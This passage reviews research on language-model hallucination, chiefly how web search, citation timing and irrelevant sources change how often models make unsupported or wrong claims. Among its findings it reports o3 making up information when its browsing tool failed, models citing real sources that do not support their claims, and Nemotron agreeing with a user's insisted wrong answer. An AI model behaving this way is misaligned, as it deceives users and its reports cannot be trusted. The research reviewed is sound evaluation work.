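Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Excluding coding, which uses a different unit, the average fell from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Opus 4.5 had the higher average from memory but the lower one with search, so ranking models without search is a poor guide to which of them will write the better sourced report.

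The rate rose with search in two cells, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on coding. Neither increase is good evidence that search does harm. The legal increase is only about 1.2 standard errors even if every legal claim is treated as independent of the others, and the coding increase is about 1.3. Most of the coding increase comes from Elixir, one of the four programming languages, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0% of 150 answers. The rate in R did not change.

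Search made no difference to GPT-5.2 Thinking's results on law, which is still surprising given how notorious invented legal citations are. One possible reason is that models are told to cite the exact page of a judgment on legal questions, and the judge rejects a citation if any detail is wrong. A search engine may easily find the case but not the page number. But Opus 4.5 improved by almost 12 points under the same rules, so this can't be the whole explanation.

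### Real references that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately. A claim whose reference fails will usually fail on content too, because the judge has no source to compare it with. Subtracting the reference failures from all failed claims gives the share of claims that cite a real, correctly described source which does not support them.

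| Percentage of claims, research questions | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Content failure | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Sound reference, unsupported content | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

Search removed most of the reference failures for both models, but the last row barely changed for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Among its claims with a sound reference, the share without support fell from 66% to 49%. But search also raised the share of claims with a sound reference from 72% to 94%, so there were more references that could fail to support a claim. For Opus 4.5, the share of soundly referenced claims without support fell further, from 74% to 24%.

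A quick check of the references therefore catches a smaller share of the bad claims when the model uses search. Suppose an editor looks up every reference in a catalogue and deletes the claims whose references do not exist or are misdescribed. The editor would catch 37% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's bad claims without search but only 12% with it, because almost all of the bad claims that remain with search cite real papers. The text written with search contains fewer bad claims overall, but finding most of them requires opening the cited paper.

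Fan and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.5 did so much better because of the sources each model chose. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. GPT-5.2 Thinking cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could presumably read in full. If that explanation is right, part of the gap between the two models comes from what their search tools could open, and a better PDF reader might close that part. Opus 4.5 would also have gained partly by making claims that an encyclopedia can support. That is a sensible way to avoid over-claiming, but it may not suit a user who wants to know what a particular paper found.

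### Errors that come back, and facts that are half known

In the three fields with citations, failure rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model reading its own earlier mistakes, since the whole conversation stays in its context. Of the 166 wrong references that GPT-5.2 gave in its first answers without search, 34 (20%) reappeared in later answers. For Opus 4.5, 10 of 256 (4%) reappeared.

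Most wrong references did not reappear, though, so direct copying may be only part of the reason. The follow-up questions might also ask for finer detail, which a model is less likely to know. Roughly the reverse happened in coding, where failure rates fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues found that coding conversations tended to start with a broad request ("build X") and narrow to a specific fix, which left the model less room to invent.

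Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Some questions asked for obscure facts about real works, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist or who wrote a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but asked about paintings and papers that the researchers had made up. The models tended to decline the questions about invented works and to answer the questions about real ones incorrectly.

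This comparison is close to one that *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* proposed for separating missing knowledge from the incentive to guess. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess seem worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. If they are right, a model is most likely to over-claim about subjects that appear only rarely in its training data, and an answer of "I've never heard of this" about an invented work is no evidence that the model will avoid over-claiming about a minor treaty or a rarely cited paper.

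The same models also declined to answer much more often on these short questions than in long answers. A short question gives the model an obvious opportunity to decline, while in a long answer it would have to interrupt a paragraph to do so or omit the detail unprompted.

### OpenAI's comparison on familiar subjects

OpenAI tested the effect of browsing when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The prompts came from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. The error rates below are percentages of claims and come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

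| | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing reduced the error rate in every row, and by far the most in biographies, where both models made about three-quarters fewer errors. This fits the theory that models make the most errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as the dates, places and job titles that fill biographies.

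The choice of model mattered at least as much as browsing. In all three rows, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors from memory than o3 made with browsing. Browsing also helped gpt-5-thinking less in absolute terms, preventing 2.7 errors per hundred claims in its biographies compared with 18.5 in o3's.

HalluHard reports much worse results for the same model. When Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking without search, 87.3% of its claims on research questions failed, as did 83.8% of those on medical guidelines. Both sets of results can be right, because they measure different things. OpenAI checked whether claims about well-documented subjects were false. Fan and colleagues checked whether a specific source, which the model had to name from memory, fully supported each claim, and the subjects were often obscure. A true statement with the wrong page number would pass OpenAI's test but fail HalluHard's.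 OpenAI's figures are more useful to a reader who wants to know how often a chatbot is wrong about a famous person, while HalluHard's are more useful for judging the footnotes in a technical report.

OpenAI's figures also depend on its own automatic grader. In a related test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI compared this grader with human checkers and found they agreed on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, it concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did. Even so, differences of a few tenths of a point between gpt-5-thinking's figures are too small to interpret. The grading may also be biased in favour of browsing, because a grader with a browser can easily confirm a claim taken from a web page, but a true claim from memory might come from a book it can't find.

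A model with a browsing tool can still lack sources if the tool fails. In another test, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, a category that includes making up the information the tool failed to provide. The rate was 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit such failures.

Comparisons with and without search only work if the questions stay the same. Google's FACTS suite tests memory in one part and search in another, but the two parts use different questions, so a gap between their scores could have causes other than search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, the memory part takes Wikipedia as its ground truth, and most models have probably learned Wikipedia better than most other texts.

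### How much models still guess from memory

How much search can help a model depends on how often the model guesses without it. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a closed-book benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A correct answer raises a model's score, a wrong answer lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

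Models have improved quickly on AA-Omniscience. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The real improvement is probably larger, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. HalluHard's closed-book figures come from late-2025 models, so they may overstate how often the newest models guess.

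The benchmark's "hallucination rate" needs careful reading. It is not the percentage of answers that are wrong. If $a$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly and $w$ is the share it answers wrongly, the rate is

$$h = \frac{w}{1-a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right, including partial answers and refusals. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%. If its score of 46 is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets 22% wrong, and its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon's published score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

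| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Fable 5.1 seems to have more knowledge than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it usually guesses when it lacks an answer, which Gemini 4 Carbon usually doesn't do. By the break-even condition, an imperfect search tool is therefore much more likely to reduce wrong answers for Fable 5.1. Search can mainly help a model like Gemini 4 Carbon answer the 37% of questions that it left open or answered only in part.

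A model that declines nearly everything will have a low rate, so a low rate is not an achievement in itself. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the October version, at 4%.

### Judging how sure the experts are

All of these experiments count unsupported or false statements. One result on misplaced confidence favours search. It comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), which used 300 statements from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who write these reports label many of their conclusions with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high confidence", depending on the evidence and on how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues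 removed the labels and asked models to restore them.

From memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three college-educated non-experts and 53.7% for a small model trained specifically for the task. Nearly all the language models tended to be overconfident, especially on statements that the scientists had labelled "low" or "medium". When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search for evidence on each statement, its accuracy rose to 89.3%. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 45.0% to 88.3%, and its average overconfidence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 of a step on the four-step scale.

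Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models can judge scientific confidence well once they have the right evidence. I would be cautious about this, 

because there is a simpler explanation. They built the test by extracting sentences from the IPCC reports that end with a confidence label in brackets. The reports are online, so a model that searches for one of these statements may find the original sentence with its label attached. In that case it is copying the answer, and the result shows only that search can find a published sentence. Lacombe and colleagues discuss the possibility that models saw the reports in training, but not that the search itself could return them. Repeating the experiment with the IPCC's own pages blocked would settle the matter.

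### What switching search on also changes

A model that searches gains evidence, but it also runs for longer, takes more steps and often writes a different kind of answer. An experiment that only turns search on or off measures the combined effect of these changes.

Extra computation alone can greatly reduce the share of claims that fail. Fan and colleagues varied how long GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering legal questions without search. Its failure rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. At high effort without search, it did better than it had at medium effort with search (35.6%). Effort made almost no difference for Opus 4.5 (44.7% to 46.2%), so its 12-point improvement with search on the same questions probably came from the sources.

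Lacombe and colleagues ran a similar control. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash think longer without search raised its accuracy by at most 3.3 points, from 41.7% to 45.0%. Beyond a short budget, more thinking lowered accuracy, to as little as 35.7%, and made the model more overconfident. Search added another 43 points. The model may have found evidence or the labels themselves, but in either case computation alone did not produce that gain.

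Another way to separate the two is to keep the search tool but remove the useful documents. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes such an experiment by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu. They used BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long chains of web searches. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly with no tools, but only 8.0% when it could search an index from which the researchers had removed every supporting document. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%, and every other model they tested this way also did worse.

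So searching doesn't help by itself, at least on these questions. The experiment doesn't show that the models made more false claims, because a model that finds nothing may properly decline to answer, which also lowers accuracy. But the closed-book result shows a problem with tests that only report scores with search on, since a model that already remembers almost half of the answers will look better at research than it is.

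The length of the answers is harder to control for. Fan and colleagues sample at most five claims from each answer, and they argue that this keeps models comparable because a model can't improve its rate just by writing less. The rates are comparable, but a rate doesn't measure how many bad claims an answer contains. Suppose a model writes 15 cited claims from memory and 60% of them fail, which makes nine. With search it writes 40 cited claims and 30% fail, which makes twelve, so the answer contains three more bad claims even though the failure rate has halved.

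This could easily happen in practice. When GPT-5.2 reasoned at high effort instead of not at all, the number of different references in its sampled legal claims rose from 647 to 920. Fan and colleagues observe that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities for error. Search could have the same effect, or the opposite one if a model writes less after reading its sources.

Search can also change which claims a model cites. HalluHard's judge skips any sentence without a citation. A model with search might cite the statements it found on a page but not the details it adds from memory, and its measured hallucination rate would then fall even if it added as many unsupported details as before. To rule this out, a study would need to extract every factual claim from both versions of an answer, cited or not, and report the number of supported and unsupported claims along with the rate.

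## Experiments on order: drafting first and finding sources afterwards

In the experiments with search on and off, a model with search could read its sources before it wrote. Drafting first is practical because it works on text from any model and gives the search a specific claim to check. But if the draft claims that the governments signed an agreement in 1987, the search starts from a date that may be wrong.

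### Early comparisons

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system of this kind. Given a finished draft, it works in four steps:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the claims in the draft, such as "When did the two governments sign?"
2. For each question, the system runs a Google search, opens five pages and keeps the most relevant snippet of four sentences.
3. The model decides whether the draft and the snippet imply the same answer to the question.
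4. If they disagree, the model edits the draft to match the snippet, changing as little as possible.

People then judged the results on passages that Google's PaLM model had written in answer to real search queries. The snippets fully supported 35.4% of the sentences before editing and 43.4% afterwards, so revision fixed only a small share of the unsupported sentences.

One reason is that RARR edits a claim only when it detects a disagreement with a source. The news notice about the fisheries agreement gives no year, so it doesn't contradict "1987", and RARR would probably leave the year in. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it can't attribute to a source. They also wanted revisions to preserve the draft. Another system, EFEC, reached 48.3% support on the same passages, but it often cut a passage to one sentence. It kept the original intent in only 16% of cases,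 compared with 90% for RARR. Some of that cutting was an improvement if the aim is to avoid unsupported details.

Small edits can also leave a draft inconsistent. In one example, the draft reasoned that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a page with the right number and changed "5" to "4", but left the conclusion unchanged. A model that had read the page first could have reasoned from the right number.

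The wording of the search also affects which sources it finds. One draft stated that California produces more peaches than Georgia. When the researchers searched for that sentence, they found an article that repeated the claim about California. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

RARR's results show how much revision improves a draft, but not whether reading the sources first would have been better. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders on factual questions. In the best retrieve-then-draft system, a model with three billion parameters answered from a Wikipedia passage. In the best draft-first system, PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, answered from memory, and a search using both the question and the answer then found a passage to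 cite. Raters judged that the passage fully supported the answer for 65.5% of questions with retrieval first and 55.6% with drafting first. But the larger model's answers matched the reference answer more often (49.5% versus 41.1%).

Neither difference is due to order alone. PaLM was 180 times larger than the small model, but it had seen only 64 examples in its prompt, while the small model had trained on the full set of practice questions. Drafting first also lost its accuracy advantage when Bohnet and colleagues used an automatic test of support to choose the passages. Retrieval first then scored higher on both support (71.4% against 59.0%) and accuracy (53.3% against 49.5%). A version of PaLM that had to recall the web address of its source had the lowest support score of the main systems, 46.0%.

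In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Tianyu Gao and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT in both orders. It either received five retrieved passages and cited them as it wrote, or answered from memory, after which a program cited the most similar passage for each statement. The questions came from their benchmark, ALCE, which consists of ambiguous factual questions (ASQA), questions whose answer is a list (QAMPARI), and "how" and "why" questions from Reddit (ELI5).

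| | Correctness, sources first | Correctness, draft first | Supported statements, sources first | Supported statements, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 15.5 |

When the model drafted first, a much smaller percentage of its statements were fully supported by their citations, though the program that added the citations never revised the text. Gao and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that answers from memory were often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, which made them hard to match. They also found that irrelevant passages could distract the model that had sources, which may be why it scored lower on correctness in two of the three sets.

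That lower score is weaker evidence for drafting from memory than it looks, because the correctness figures in the table measure how much of the reference answer appears in the response, without penalizing false additions. For QAMPARI, the researchers also measured precision, the share of listed answers that were right, and it was almost the same in both orders (20.8% with sources first and 19.8% from memory).

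Research on revising drafts has continued, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) still used RARR as a baseline.

### Citing during writing or afterwards

Saxena and colleagues (2025) viewed late citation more favourably and recommended it as the default for high-stakes uses. They used four datasets: ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers that need a citation) and FEVER (short claims to verify). All but one of the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model.

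Two university library staff rated 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. When the system added citations after writing, the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers, compared with 69% when it cited during writing. The "citation hallucination" rate was also slightly lower (37% compared with 41%). This rate counts both invented sources and real ones missing from the dataset's reference collection.

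The automatic scores give a more mixed picture. These are the results for the standard methods with retrieval, in per cent:

| | Correctness, citing during writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing during writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
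| FEVER | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Correctness combines precision (the share of the system's citations that are right) with recall (the share of the reference citations that it found). Citing during writing scored better on correctness on three of the four datasets, though by only one point on REASONS. Citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four. But coverage is hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define it almost the same way as recall, yet when the model cited during writing without retrieval, its coverage on REASONS was 95% and its recall was 2%.

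The trade-off between precision and coverage was sharpest among the more elaborate methods on FEVER. A method that reasons step by step and cites as it writes had 100% precision but 27% coverage, while one that adds and checks citations afterwards had 83% precision and 74% coverage.

Retrieval usually made more difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited while writing, and from 21% to 67% when it cited afterwards. Retrieval raised correctness in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was citing afterwards on ALCE, where correctness fell from 88% without retrieval to 34% with it. The run without retrieval had perfect precision, which is implausible for a small model recalling sources from memory, so the exception is probably due to the set-up or the scoring.

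The human ratings don't show whether drafting from memory is safer, because the study doesn't test this. In the standard runs with retrieval, the system searched before it prompted the model, whether citations were added during writing or afterwards. These runs therefore compare the columns of the earlier two-by-two table (when citations appear), not the rows (when sources arrive). In the runs without retrieval, the prompt for citing during writing included numbered sentences to cite and the prompt for citing afterwards included none, so the effect of having sources can't be separated from the effect of when citations were added.

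Some of the tasks also leave the model little room to over-claim. When a system cites afterwards on FEVER, it finds a source for a claim supplied by the dataset, and in REASONS the sentence comes from a published paper. The system can't add an unsupported year to a sentence it isn't allowed to change, so these tasks measure how well it finds sources, not how carefully it writes.

The human ratings average over all of these conditions. They are reasonable evidence about a system like Anthropic's, which has its sources before it drafts, but provide little evidence about a chatbot that writes from memory and searches for support later.

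### Matching a finished answer to known documents

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. In their method, FullCite, a model reads a few documents and follows each claim in its answer with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation. They compared it with "generate-then-retrieve", in which the model answers first and a search program then matches the answer's sentences to passages in the documents.

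The name of FullCite's "posthoc" version is confusing, because the model still reads the documents first and cites as it writes. The later step only repairs quotations that are slightly wrong. The table compares this version with generate-then-retrieve, both using Gemma-3-12B. The first two columns are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the third measures how close in meaning each claim is to its cited passage.

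| | Right document | Right passage | Similarity to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, generate-then-retrieve | 93.7 | 75.1 | 42.9 |
| ASQA, FullCite | 53.2 | 41.8 | 73.5 |
| ExpertQA, generate-then-retrieve | 82.5 | 32.7 | 42.4 |
| ExpertQA, FullCite | 44.2 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| BioASQ, generate-then-retrieve | 47.4 | 16.8 | 57.3 |
| BioASQ, FullCite | 43.4 | 20.9 | 71.9 |

Generate-then-retrieve was much better at finding the right document on ASQA and ExpertQA, but the test made this easy. The program chose from documents that the researchers had already selected for each question (an average of 1.6 for ASQA and 3.3 for ExpertQA) instead of searching the web. On BioASQ, which had five documents per question, the advantage nearly disappeared.

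Generate-then-retrieve has lower similarity scores on all three datasets, and the lowest of any method in the study on ASQA and ExpertQA. We would expect this if the program often found the right page for a claim that the page doesn't fully support. But Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that similarity is probably inflated when a model writes the claim and the citation together, whether or not the source supports the claim. The scores are therefore consistent with the ALCE result but not strong evidence for it.

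### Citations for claims the model has already settled on

Even when a model has the sources from the start, it can take its answer from parametric memory and then cite a document that seems to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement, and influenced what the model wrote.

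If someone asks for the capital of Germany, for example, a model could copy "Berlin" from a document, or recall it and then cite the same document. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases. This does little harm as long as the document supports the claim. But a model that searches for support after answering may cite a document that merely contains the right words, such as a page about nightlife in Berlin.

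Wallat and colleagues tested for this kind of word matching in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to write from retrieved documents:

1. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages, with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added the phrase to the end of a different document, where it had no factual context.
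4. They ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

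A document on the right subject that contains the right words can thus be cited for a claim it does not support. For example, the fisheries notice could be cited for a sentence that contains "1987".

The study's abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, which overstates the result. The figure is the rate at which the model cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that it post-rationalised. The test also can't determine whether the model answered from parametric memory or copied the answer from one passage and then carelessly cited another that contains the same words. The citation is wrong in either case.

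Cohere's prompt may have contributed to the problem. It has the model predict which documents to cite, write the answer without citations, and then write it again with them. The experiment therefore tested a model that had its sources before drafting but added citations afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested only this model and called for work on others.

The Decoder mentions a more recent benchmark from Peking University on which leading models often gave the right answer about a document but cited the wrong source for it.

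### Search agents that start from a guess

Research agents alternate between searching and writing, so they could check each guess before relying on it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how far they do this. In the blocked-search test, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% with no tools and 8.0% with the supporting documents removed. The average across six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

These scores count a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, so they overstate what a model can recall in one attempt. If MiniMax M2.5 had the same chance $p$ of answering each question, and its attempts were independent, then

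$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.445, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 0.14$$

If it instead always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest, its accuracy on one attempt would be 44.5%. The true figure is probably in between. The comparison with blocked search is still fair, because both conditions allowed four attempts.

The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds in only 25% to 32% of cases.

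An agent can reasonably search on a hunch, as human researchers constantly do, but this becomes a problem if it keeps testing its own ideas while ignoring what it has found. The low rate of evidence use suggests that this happens often, although an agent could have used a passage after the three-round limit.

The researchers call this pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm answers they already have. The blocked-search result only partly supports this. An agent that kept its guess regardless of the evidence would have kept its closed-book score, but these agents lost most of theirs. They may have become less likely to give an answer they couldn't confirm, been misled by similar-looking documents, or run out of time.

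The researchers wrote 335 new questions to test agents on facts they can't recall from memory. Each question depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a minor software vulnerability or an earthquake record. No model answered more than 2% of them without tools. With search, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% per attempt, 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp.

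The new questions don't seem harder to research. People using web search solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. Much of the agents' success on BrowseComp therefore seems to depend on starting with a good guess. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last of the eleven models on BrowseComp to sixth on the new questions.

### Correcting an answer that the model has already given

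A model may be less likely to abandon a guess once it is part of the conversation. Results from HalluHard hint at this: GPT-5.2 repeated a fifth of the wrong references from its first answers. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly tested it directly. They asked four open-weight models questions from a version of BrowseComp and recorded their wrong answers. They then asked the questions again with documents supplied, and sometimes included the model's wrong answer as an earlier turn.

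In the main condition, the supplied text contained the right answer. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the conversation also contained the wrong answer.

| | Accuracy with no earlier answer | Model had stated "The answer is …" | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 96.5% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 | −12.6 |
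| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models corrected their confident errors almost every time, but Nemotron repeated its wrong answer in 27.5% of cases, even though the right one was in the text. If the second pass finds the right passage, drafting first is therefore not a serious handicap for every model.

The last column is relevant to anyone who pastes a draft into a chatbot and asks it to confirm the facts. Nemotron often agreed with the user, naming the wrong answer in 49.1% of cases. When gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy, it more often declined to answer than agreed. This condition changes the speaker and the wording and adds a request for confirmation, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

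The earlier answer had a larger effect when the supplied documents were on the right subject but lacked the answer. When the model gave a definite answer in this condition, it repeated the earlier wrong answer 81.8% of the time if that answer was confident and 58.6% of the time if it was hedged ("My best guess is …"). A confident earlier answer also made Gemma much less likely to abstain. Gemma declined to answer in 383 cases when the conversation contained no earlier answer. When the conversation contained its own confident error, Gemma repeated the error in 160 of those cases.

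For over-claiming, this is the strongest evidence against drafting first. Both conditions used the same documents, so the retrieved text alone can't explain the difference in abstentions. The earlier answer turned many abstentions into confident errors. A draft that contains "1987" could likewise lead a model to state a year it would have left out if it had started from the notice.

Jeripity Venkata found the same tendency in an earlier experiment, where models followed a false sentence less often if they had already given their own answer. Committing to an answer seems to make a model less likely to change it, whether or not the source is right. This helps when the answer is right and the source is wrong. But a model that drafts from memory is most likely to be wrong on obscure subjects, where it most needs the source.

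Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves. Adding a hedged wrong guess to the conversation raised the share of answers matching the guess from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Nemotron repeated the guess in 21 runs and retrieved the page with the right answer in none of them. Qwen3.5 repeated the guess in ten runs, of which it had retrieved the page in eight but opened it in only three.

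Better search results didn't solve this. Returning 20 results per search instead of five increased the share of relevant pages that the agents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results. The agents still opened a page with the decisive passage in fewer than half the runs.

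Putting the decisive passage into the context worked much better. It raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with supplying an unhelpful passage. A system that checks drafts should therefore give the model the relevant text instead of a list of links.

Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned nothing. The study counts these runs as failures, although an empty reply makes no false claims.

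## Experiments with sources that do not contain the answer

A search often returns pages on the right subject that lack the answer, like the news notice that gives no year for the fisheries agreement. Experiments with such pages seem to conflict. The extra text led models to answer questions they had declined without it in some experiments, and to decline questions they could have answered from memory in others.

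### Sufficient and insufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Sufficient Context* whether retrieval systems fail because the sources lack the answer or because the model misuses them. They call a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from it, even if that answer is false. For example, a page that wrongly dates the agreement to 1978 is still sufficient for the question of when the governments signed it. A system can therefore judge whether a context is sufficient without knowing the right answer.

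One of their examples is the question "What country does Ali live in?" with a text stating that Ali lives in Paris. The text is insufficient to answer the question because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

To label questions in bulk, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A simpler method, checking whether the text contains the right answer, matched human labels in 81% of cases, but it requires already knowing the answer.

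They then applied this automatic rater to three sets of questions. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages, and 77% of its questions had sufficient context. In Musique and HotPotQA, which require a model to combine several facts, fewer than half of the questions did.

### Fewer abstentions with sources

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 with and without retrieved text. Adding the text lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that adding any text makes a model more confident.

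It is unclear which questions these figures cover. Joren and colleagues link Gemini's 100% to FreshQA, where many answers depend on the date. But Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA questions correctly with retrieval, so it could have abstained on at most 36%, not 52%. Its accuracy on the other two datasets is also too high for it to have abstained on 52%. The three models' figures may therefore not be comparable.

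Fewer abstentions also don't necessarily mean more over-claiming, because a model with good sources should answer more often. If Gemini's 18.6% comes from FreshQA too, it answered about 78% of the questions correctly and only about 3% wrongly. In that case, it correctly answered nearly all of the questions it no longer abstained from.

The human-labelled cases give more direct evidence. In 52 of the 115, the context was insufficient:

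| Insufficient context | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

With sufficient context, Claude was wrong only 3.2% of the time, much less often than when the text lacked the answer. GPT-4o was wrong about equally often in both cases (12.7% with sufficient context). These figures show that models often answer when they shouldn't, but they don't show that the text caused this. Testing that would require closed-book answers to the same 52 questions.

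### Choosing when to answer

On the three larger datasets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose context the rater found insufficient. A system that declined all such questions would lose these correct answers. Some came from training or from a correct guess on a yes-or-no question. For others, the text supplied one fact and the model supplied the other from training.

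Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's label, for which they used a smaller and cheaper model, with the answering model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) turns the two into a predicted risk of error, and the system declines to answer when the risk is above a chosen limit. A hospital could set the limit low and accept more refusals.

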